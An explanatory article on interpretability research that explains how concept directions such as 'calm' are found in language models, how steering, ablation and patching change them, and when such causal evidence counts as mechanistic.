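# When is a causal claim about a concept feature in a language model mechanistic?

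## What is a concept feature, and how is one found and changed?

A concept feature is a direction, or a small set of directions, in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to represent something a person can understand, such as calm, toxicity or grammatical number. Work on such features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Researchers typically find a feature, change it while the model runs, and report that this changed the output, which is a causal claim. The claim is also mechanistic if it describes how the model produces the behaviour when nobody interferes. Whether the evidence supports a mechanistic claim depends a good deal on how the researchers found and changed the feature.

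### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations. The model's weights are set during training and then stay the same for every text.

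At each token position one running vector carries the result from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it, so the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

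h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so an experimenter who adds something at layer 10 can affect all the layers above. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 1,207th, to represent a concept such as "calm".

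### A concept as a direction

Early interpretability work looked at single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore moved to directions, which combine many coordinates. Some researchers split the network's activations into parts and then ask what each part does. Others start from a human concept and look for something in the network that corresponds to it.

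If calm has a direction d, the amount of calm in an activation h is how far h extends along d. This is the dot product d̂·h, where d̂ is d rescaled to length one. The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This method relies on an empirical assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are best represented as directions, from a weak version, that some are. The evidence favours the weak version, since some concepts seem to need curved surfaces or several interacting directions. Even where one direction works, as with a model's tendency to refuse requests, other structures may represent the same concept.

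### Three ways to find a direction

**Difference of means.** The simplest method needs two piles of text, one calm and one not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the stream at one layer, averages over each pile and subtracts:

d = mean(h on calm texts) − mean(h on other texts)

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a calm direction in this way for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the average across emotions. The "other texts" here are stories about other emotions, so the subtraction removes what all the emotional stories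 have in common. Using emotionally neutral texts for the comparison would have given a different vector. They also removed the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral transcripts, because these had sometimes disturbed the readings.

The resulting directions look sensible. In a large set of documents unrelated to the stories, each emotion direction gave high readings on text that illustrated its emotion. When the team projected the calm direction directly onto the model's output vocabulary, it raised the scores of tokens such as "relax" and "enjoyed" and lowered the score of "desperate". *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) computes its emotion directions by much the same subtraction, then scales each to length one.

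**A linear probe.** A probe is a small classifier that takes the activation as its input:

p(calm) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples, and w then serves as the direction. This direction can differ from the difference of means, because training chooses w to separate the two groups of activations. An accurate probe shows that calm can be read from the activations, though the later layers may never use that information.

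**A sparse autoencoder (SAE).** Both methods above require someone to have thought of calm beforehand. An SAE does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

decoder: ĥ = W_out z + b_out

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z holds one strength for each dictionary entry, and each column of W_out is one direction. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

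‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term rewards a faithful copy of h, the second penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer variants replace the penalty with a threshold or a fixed cap on the number of active entries. The dictionaries are large. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 131,072 entries for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. A second training run from a different random start can yield a substantially different set of entries.

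### How an SAE feature gets its name

A dictionary entry has an index number but no stated meaning. The usual way to interpret one, formalised in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is to find the K passages in a large corpus on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Millions of features are too many for people to interpret by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses another language model. They ran 10 million tokens through the model under study and its SAEs. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and had it write a short description. To test the description, they gave it to a language model with new excerpts and had that model predict which ones activate the feature. Labelling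 a million features this way would cost about $200.

The label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the most active passages tend to be crisp and to fit those passages well, but they miss the rest of the feature's range. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds ten documents that don't activate the feature, so that the label has to name something that distinguishes the active documents from the inactive ones.

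A label of this kind describes the texts that trigger a feature. If an SAE feature is labelled "calm", a language model classified those texts as calm, but raising the feature may not make the output calmer. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that, when active, makes the output include words associated with reputation, although the texts that trigger it have no simple description.

### Three ways to change it

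**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αd

A positive α pushes towards calm and a negative α away from it. The experimenter chooses the layer, the token positions and the strength α. The layer and α together are the operating point.

**Ablation** by projection takes out whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

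h' = h − (h·d̂)d̂

**Activation patching** transplants a value from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on text A and records an activation, then runs it on text B and puts the recorded activation in place of B's own. All later layers compute as usual. The effect is the change in some measure of the output, for instance the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. To test a direction and not the whole vector, one transplants only the part along d̂:

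h'_B = h_B + ((h_A − h_B)·d̂)d̂

In steering, the experimenter chooses how much calm to add. Patching instead copies the amount from the model's activations on a real text, so the value along the direction is at least one the model has produced itself.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions. Two calm texts give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Two other texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference of means is d = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so d̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 for the calm texts and 2.8 for the others.

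Suppose a new text has activation h = (5, 0). Its reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0, close to the readings of the texts that are not calm. The table shows what each intervention does to h. In the patching row, text A is the first calm text, which has activation (4, 6) and reading 7.2.

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | Calm reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (5, 0) + (3, 4) | (8, 4) | 8.0 |
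| Ablation | (5, 0) − 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0.0 |
| Patching along d̂ | (5, 0) + 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (7.52, 3.36) | 7.2 |

In the ablation row, projection reduces the reading to zero. Ordinary texts without calm average 2.8, and none in the data read as low as zero. To avoid this mismatch, some experimenters substitute an average value.

### Why strength is a fraction of the norm

The norm of an activation, ‖h‖, is its length. In the example, ‖h‖ = 5, and steering with α = 1 added a vector of the same length. At a layer where activations had length 50, that vector would be only a tenth as long as the activation. Norms in real models differ by this much and more. They rise steeply with depth in every model that *Angular Steering* (2025) examined, because each layer adds its output to the existing activation. They also vary between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation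 Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the ratio of the raw concept direction's length to the activation's length in Qwen3 models of several sizes. The ratios ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear dependence on size, so steering with α = 1 can produce quite different relative changes in two of these models.

Many papers therefore state strength as a fraction c of the norm:

h' = h + c‖h‖d̂

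With c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation, at any layer and in any model. Papers differ in which activation norm they use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the norm of the activation being edited, so the length of the added vector varies from token to token, while Sofroniew and colleagues use the average norm at the layer over a large dataset.

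Measuring a push as a fraction c of the average norm does not settle how large a push is too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that handles both images and text, reports average norms of about 244 to 391 at three layers and emotion directions with lengths of 33 to 59. In that model, a push about as long as these directions has c ≈ 0.15. A push of c = 1 would be roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and it would be expected to produce broken text rather than a stronger emotion. In the Qwen3 models of Wu and colleagues, c = 0.5 would be about two to four times the gap between texts with the concept and texts without it.

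### Choosing a setting and evaluating it

Someone who steers a model toward calm has to choose a layer and a strength, and the natural way is to try many settings and keep the best. The score of the chosen setting is then too high, because it did best partly by luck on those particular examples. Testing it on held-out data avoids this bias. Held-out examples are ones used neither to find the direction nor to choose its settings. The term is often used more loosely. Tan and colleagues, for example, calibrate steering strength on five prompts that they call held-out, meaning separate from the final evaluation. By the stricter definition, those five are selection data and only the final prompts are held out.

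*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses separate examples for each stage. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Raj uses 900 examples to build the direction, 300 to choose the layer and 300 for the final test. From a grid of strengths between −2 and 2, Raj picks the one with the largest effect among those that keep the loss of accuracy on three general ability benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then fixes the setting and does not change it if the final test fails.

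Across four models and seven behaviours, the size of the steering effect carried over well to new examples, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Compliance with the limit on side effects carried over much less well. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, every chosen nonzero setting met the limit on the questions used to choose it, but only 37.5% both steered the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did both.

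Picking the feature carries the same risk. Wu and colleagues selected the single neuron that best distinguished each concept and scored it on a standard measure of separation. In one representative model, the score was about 6 on the examples used for selection and about 2 on new ones, and for several concepts the neuron did worse than a baseline built from made-up concepts.

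## What does "mechanistic" add to "causal"?

Held-out tests can show that steering towards calm reliably makes a model's replies calmer, but they don't show whether the model normally produces calm replies that way. Similarly, pushing a car makes it move, but the push isn't part of how the car drives. Philosophers of science have worked on this difference for decades, and their accounts give fairly exact conditions for calling something a cause and for calling it part of a mechanism.

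### Causes and interventions

Interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed, ties causes to experiments. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, while leaving alone everything else that matters to Y, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms. Moving the needle by hand brings no storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(…) for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it:

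P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

A manipulation counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. It alone sets X, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. It has no cause that also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. It leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

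The second condition rules out placebo effects, in which taking a pill helps the patient although the drug does nothing.

Let X be the calm reading d̂·h and Y the calmness of the reply. Steering does not meet the first condition, because it adds to the reading the text produced instead of replacing it. Ablation and patching along d̂ do set the reading. The second and fourth conditions are harder to meet. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, steering moved an activation from (5, 0) to (8, 4). If politeness had the direction (1, 0), the same push would raise the politeness reading from 5 to 8, and the extra politeness might be what makes the reply calmer. In general, adding αd changes the reading along any other unit direction ê by α(ê·d), which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles.

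The size of X's causal effect on Y is the difference in Y between setting X to x and setting it to x′, in given background circumstances. An effect measured at one operating point on one set of prompts may therefore differ at another operating point or on other prompts. A cause can also show no overall effect. If X raises Y by one route and lowers it equally by another, changing X doesn't change Y unless the experimenter holds fixed a variable on one of the routes.

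### Mechanisms and their parts

Describing a mechanism takes more than listing causes. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. In a diagram of the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow represents an activity, and an arrow nobody can explain is a gap in the explanation.

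By this standard, "calm direction → calm reply" names a cause and an effect but no mechanism. To supply one, a researcher would have to identify the parts of the transformer involved, such as particular MLPs or attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part), and describe what each one does to the stream and in what order. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that the parts must be modular, meaning that the behaviour of one could in principle be changed without changing the others.

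In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a whole. Something passes if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes it. Critics replied that the second condition makes no sense as an intervention, because a part's activity belongs to the activity of the whole, so nobody can change the whole first and then wait for an effect on the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich respond in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by replacing "the whole" with the input that starts the process and the output that ends it. Their revised test requires four results, which they illustrate with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The right-hand column applies the test to a calm direction.

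| Result | Roundworm | Calm direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the part disrupts the output | With a touch neuron disabled, a tap no longer makes the worm back up | With the direction ablated, a soothing text no longer makes the reply calm |
| Stimulating the part produces the output | Current in the neuron makes the worm back up | Steering makes the reply calm |
| The normal input changes the part while producing the output | A tap makes the neuron fire as the worm backs up | A soothing text raises the calm reading and makes the reply calm |
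| The values match | The current makes the neuron fire as a tap does | The steered reading lies in the range that real texts produce |

The matching requirement matters a good deal for steering. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing cannot kill it. Both effects are real, but together they do not show that the neuron's firing links brushing to cell death, because the firing rates differ. Steering has the same defect when the push is several times larger than any contrast between real texts.

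On this account, passing all four tests is sufficient for being a part but not necessary. Removing one kidney may change nothing measurable because the other compensates. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the pedal spindle in place, belongs to the drive mechanism although no one can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. The test also requires that the experimenter can act on the part alone. That is a fair assumption for a neuron with an electrode in it, but much less safe for a direction that overlaps with others.

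### Five claims about a calm direction

Reports that a model "has a calm feature" can mean at least five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. **Readability:** a probe can read calm from the direction.
2. **Control:** adding the direction makes replies calmer.
3. **Dependence:** replies that would have been calm become less calm without the direction.
4. **Mediation:** when a soothing text makes a reply calmer, it does so at least partly through the direction.
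5. **Wiring:** researchers know which components set the calm reading and which later components use it.

A feature is readable if it accurately predicts the concept on held-out text, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A claim that the feature controls behavior requires a steering experiment with settings fixed in advance and effects specific enough to show that steering did more than disturb the model in general. Even if the experiment succeeds, the model may never use that direction without intervention.

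To test dependence, one ablates the direction on texts that normally lead to calm replies and checks that unrelated abilities survive, since a broken model will also fail to sound calm. A null result is hard to interpret because other components may compensate for the missing direction. Geneticists have the same problem when a second gene takes over after they disable the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their remedy: they hold the backup gene inactive and then vary the first one. In a language model, one can similarly freeze the suspected backup components while ablating the direction. Because of this redundancy, the five claims do not strictly imply one another. For example, a direction may carry the effect of normal inputs even though the model still produces calm replies without it.

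Mediation brings the input into the experiment. Take a soothing text and a tense one, and let Y be the calmness of the reply:

total effect = Y(soothing) − Y(tense)

effect through the direction = Y(tense, with the calm reading from soothing) − Y(tense)

Suppose the reply to the soothing text scores 8 and the reply to the tense text scores 3, and patching the calm reading from the soothing text into the tense run raises its score to 6. Then 3 of the 5 points can pass through the direction. The reverse experiment patches the tense text's reading into the soothing run. If the score falls only from 8 to 7, other routes can carry 4 of the 5 points when the direction does not, and it would be wrong to call the direction "the calm mechanism". Both experiments combine a reading from one text with the rest of an activation from another. No text may ever produce that combination, so the patch could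 still act through a hidden pathway.

Evidence about wiring has to cover both sides of the direction. Upstream, the architecture helps. Because the stream is a sum, the calm reading at layer ℓ splits exactly into one contribution per component:

d̂·h_ℓ = d̂·h₀ + (d̂·Attn₁ + d̂·MLP₁) + … + (d̂·Attn_ℓ + d̂·MLP_ℓ)

The largest terms in the sum identify the components that contributed most to the calm reading. Finding out why those components responded to a soothing text requires interventions on their own inputs. The reading's downstream effects can't be broken into a similar sum, because later components transform the stream in nonlinear ways. The researcher has to change the calm reading in the input to one later component at a time and measure the effect on the reply.

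If a mechanistic claim describes how the model produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes, then mediation is the first of the five to qualify, though only as a partial description. A direction can be readable and can control the behaviour even if it plays no part in the model's normal operation. Dependence comes closer to qualifying, but ablation can damage a process without showing what normally produces the behaviour.

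### Pearl's rungs and the limits of the evidence

Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a model's refusals. The first rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations predict that the model will refuse. If they do, refusal can be decoded at that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it. The second rung covers interventions, such as whether replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses. If it does, the result holds for the conditions tested, but does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism. The third rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful request that a user had tricked it into answering. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next.

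Readability is on the first rung, and control is on the second. Dependence is on the second rung as an average over many texts and on the third as a claim about one text. Mediation is on the third rung because a mediation claim is about what the reply to one text would have been if the reading had been the one that another text produces.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For language models, this seems too pessimistic in one respect. A researcher can run the same text through the same weights with and without an edit and compare the two outputs exactly, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher still can't be sure whether the edit changes only calm, or which other quantities should have been held fixed.

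To make such doubts explicit, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in rated calmness after adding the direction. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as adding the direction at layer 20 with a size of up to a tenth of the activation norm. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence does not distinguish. After a successful steering experiment, this class might still include "the direction represents calm", "it represents politeness" and "it represents the absence of desperation".

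A different kind of experiment can shrink the equivalence class when more data of the same kind cannot. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them repeatedly reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals it at once. Texts that are calm but rude, or polite but agitated, can play the magnet's role in separating calm from politeness.

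SAEs have the problem in a mathematical form. Suppose an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct activations with a certain error. Take any invertible transformation a, apply its inverse after the encoder and a itself before the decoder, and the two cancel:

q(a(a⁻¹(r(h)))) = q(r(h))

The reconstruction error is the same, but the new features are mixtures of the old ones, so reconstruction error alone cannot identify the "true" features. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but several different sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

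Loose wording makes the gap between claim and evidence hard to see. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's verbs suggested. About half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This result depends on which verbs are assigned to which rungs. The study counted "encodes" as a strong word, for example, though many researchers use it only to mean that a probe works. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

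### Identification assumptions and an audit

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support the stated causal claim rather than a rival one. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list such assumptions by method. Activation patching assumes that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant ones, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. Naming SAE features as causes assumes that the dictionary matches the model's own features, that those features do not split into smaller ones, and that no important ones are missing. Ablating what a probe finds assumes that the concept lies in a small part of the activations and that the ablation removes all of it.

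Lin and Liu object to papers that report a good score in place of such assumptions. A large patching effect shows that the intervention changed something, but not that the change happened through the proposed mechanism. Experimenters have since found cases where it did not.

To see how common this is, they audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them. None included what they counted as a falsifiability test, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five offered a validation score as causal support without separating validation from identification, and three more separated the two only partially. The two that fully separated them were both about how such methods fail.

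Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of an identification argument, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one coder judged them, so we can infer little from the results about the field as a whole. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Abstracts don't have sections on assumptions, so the coders were almost certain to find none, whatever the full papers contained. The coders also agreed little on some items. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When another coder judged the 30 papers again, kappa with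 the earlier verdicts on that item was 0.08.

Lin and Liu also describe some of the audited papers incorrectly. They criticise a 2023 study of a circuit in GPT-2 Small for not engaging with an objection that other researchers published in 2024. They write that this study patched 10 attention heads, but its circuit contains 26. They also say that Anthropic's 2023 SAE study used GPT-2, but it used a one-layer transformer. These errors don't undermine the argument for disclosure, which rests on logic, not on the counts, but they are a reason to check any single coding against the original paper.

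The disclosure norm that Lin and Liu propose has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

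A study of the calm direction might claim, based on patching, that the direction mediates the effect of soothing texts. It would assume that the rating scale measures calm and not politeness. Rude but calm replies would test this assumption, and if raters scored them as agitated, the study could make a claim only about a mixture of calm and politeness. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real falsifiers from ones included as a formality.

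### Narrow and broad meanings of "mechanistic"

The label "mechanistic" is a poor guide to which of the five claims a paper supports. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers the causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output through its internal representations. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, including a probe with no intervention. The other two senses are social. One covers work by people from the community that formed around the term, and the other covers all interpretability research. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels of an image.

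Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the early work in the field. One example is the work on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what followed it. An end-to-end account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the attended token into a prediction.

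Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a definition close to the strict end. They hold that a mechanistic explanation concerns the model itself and not the software around it, refers to things that exist in the network, gives a continuous causal chain, and is falsifiable. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up answers in a table can give the same products, but a description of the first would misdescribe how the second works.

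### Are prediction and control enough?

Many researchers doubt that a full mechanism is worth the effort. Joshi and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose a task on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judge a method by how well it does on that task. By this pragmatic standard, a calm direction that reliably steers replies is useful whether or not the model normally uses it. Pragmatists also have a good argument against judging methods by internal scores, which Joshi and colleagues accept, that low reconstruction error and well-fitting labels are weak evidence of what the model has learned.

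They reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations, and it may not if the method relied on something that merely accompanied calm in the test data. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of text. Knowing why a method works would help predict when it will stop working.

A pragmatist can answer that researchers should then test on more kinds of text, which takes less work than finding a mechanism and directly measures what they care about. That answer seems right when researchers can sample the conditions of use in advance. It is much weaker when they can't, as with a safety monitor that has to work on attacks nobody has invented yet. Even there, the strict approach gives only a conditional guarantee, because identifiability theorems rest on assumptions about the data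 that someone has to check in deployment too.

Saphra and Wiegreffe object to the demand for completeness, arguing that a complete causal account of a complex system would be too burdensome to use, so every explanation has to simplify. Although Ayonrinde and Jaburi are strict about what counts as mechanistic, they accept that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. For example, crude steering needs less precision than a guarantee about a critical system.

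Joshi and colleagues ask how much ambiguity in the recovered features each use can tolerate. A classifier that separates calm text from other text still works if the recovered features are linear mixtures of the true ones. For steering, it may be enough to find the right group of dimensions, even if the concepts within the group remain mixed. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing related knowledge requires recovering each feature separately.

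## What do steering and removal experiments show?

Steering and ablation test two of the five claims about a calm direction. Steering tests control, meaning whether adding the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. Ablation tests dependence, meaning whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results.

| | Ablation changes the behaviour | Ablation changes nothing |
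|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the behaviour | The direction can produce the behaviour, and the behaviour depends on it | Another part of the model makes up for the loss, or the model doesn't normally use the direction |
| Steering changes nothing | The behaviour needs the direction and something else too, or the ablation did general damage | The direction only accompanies the behaviour, or the experimenter chose a poor layer or strength |

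Steering with a negative strength cannot substitute for ablation. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, projection reduced the calm reading from 3.0 to 0, whereas subtracting the calm vector would have reduced it to −2.0, lower than any reading in the data.

An ablation experiment also has to measure the right outcome. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then erased the direction that separated the answers and trained a probe on what remained. In Qwen2-7B, the probe's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.505. (AUC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) They correctly conclude that the direction is necessary for detection, but their probe does the detecting, so the experiment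 doesn't show whether the model would answer more questions wrongly without the direction. Their test of how many dimensions the "causal" signal occupies has the same limit, because it swaps parts of stored activations and checks whether a classifier's output changes.

### How a model can hide a dependence

Suppose two directions both signal calm, and the later layers produce a calm reply if the activation along either one is high. When both are high, ablating only one doesn't change the reply. Someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the calm reply depends on at least one of them being high.

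Self-repair is a related problem, in which later components change their own output when an earlier one goes missing. Say the calm direction contributes 2 points to a reply's calmness. When the experimenter removes it, an attention head that had contributed nothing now adds 1.5 points:

measured drop = direct contribution − compensation = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

Some compensation follows from the architecture alone. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. For example, the activation (3, 4), whose first coordinate represents calm and second represents politeness, becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length one. Removing calm leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). Politeness rises from 0.8 to 1 even though only calm was removed. If politeness also makes replies calmer, this rise hides part of the effect of removing calm.

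Removing several suspected backups together can expose a hidden dependence, but it also changes the activation more, so the experiment needs a control that changes the activation by the same amount.

### Reading is not control

Developers usually give a model its standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made the system prompt and user message conflict, for instance by asking for JSON (a data format) in one and plain text in the other. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of these trials. A probe on the activations just before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the wording reached 0.80, so the activations carried a good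 deal more predictive information than those three features.

The team then steered the model at layer 12 on four kinds of conflict, with 768 replies per setting. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 0.132 of its intelligible replies. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised the share only to 0.156 and also caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one per kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. At a somewhat lower strength, the probes used singly gave between 0.11 and 0.26, and their average gave 0.395. The 0.530 is the best result from several strengths tested on the same prompts, so it is probably a little high, but a lucky choice of strength is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

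The way the best-separating direction is computed suggests why it steers badly:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations for the two outcomes, and Σ records how activations vary within each outcome. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ turns v away from anything that varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds the concept s plus some unrelated quantity n, and the second holds n alone:

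h = (s + n, n)

Suppose a model's activations have the form (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is noise. The dot product with (1, −1) recovers the concept exactly, because (s + n) − n = s. But texts with more of the concept differ from other texts along (1, 0). Steering with (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which later layers may treat as a change in n. A direction that measures a concept accurately may therefore have side effects when used for steering.

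Looking at which texts activate a feature can still be a good way to find candidates for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the topic tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They kept features that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others, then dropped those that scored low on a measure of effect on the output. The remaining features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting the model for the topic. Features chosen only by the posts they were active on also produced their labelled topics surprisingly often. An earlier benchmark found that SAE features steered poorly, seemingly in part because it used badly chosen or badly labelled ones.

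### Directions that push backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that some directions that detect a concept very well suppress it when added. They computed each direction as a difference of means at the output of an individual attention head, for five concepts in three models. One wealth-seeking direction in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less at every step of the range they tested.

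They collected three such directions for each of the 15 pairs of model and concept. They searched many heads, kept the strongest cases and measured those again on new questions, so the result shows that inverted directions exist but not how common they are. Earlier work had found that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a minority of inputs, whereas these directions have the opposite effect on average, so reversing their sign corrects it.

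Torop and colleagues decide when to reverse the sign by steering one head and checking later heads that also detect the concept. If the later heads' readings fall as the steered head's reading rises, the direction is probably inverted. This rule classified 82% of 90 directions correctly without generating any text. Adding it to a standard method that steers many heads at once improved results in 27 of 30 tests, by 0.9% to 138%. The researchers offer the pattern as a diagnostic, not an explanation. One possible explanation is that a head is active on wealth-seeking text because it helps to restrain wealth-seeking, so strengthening the head would reduce it.

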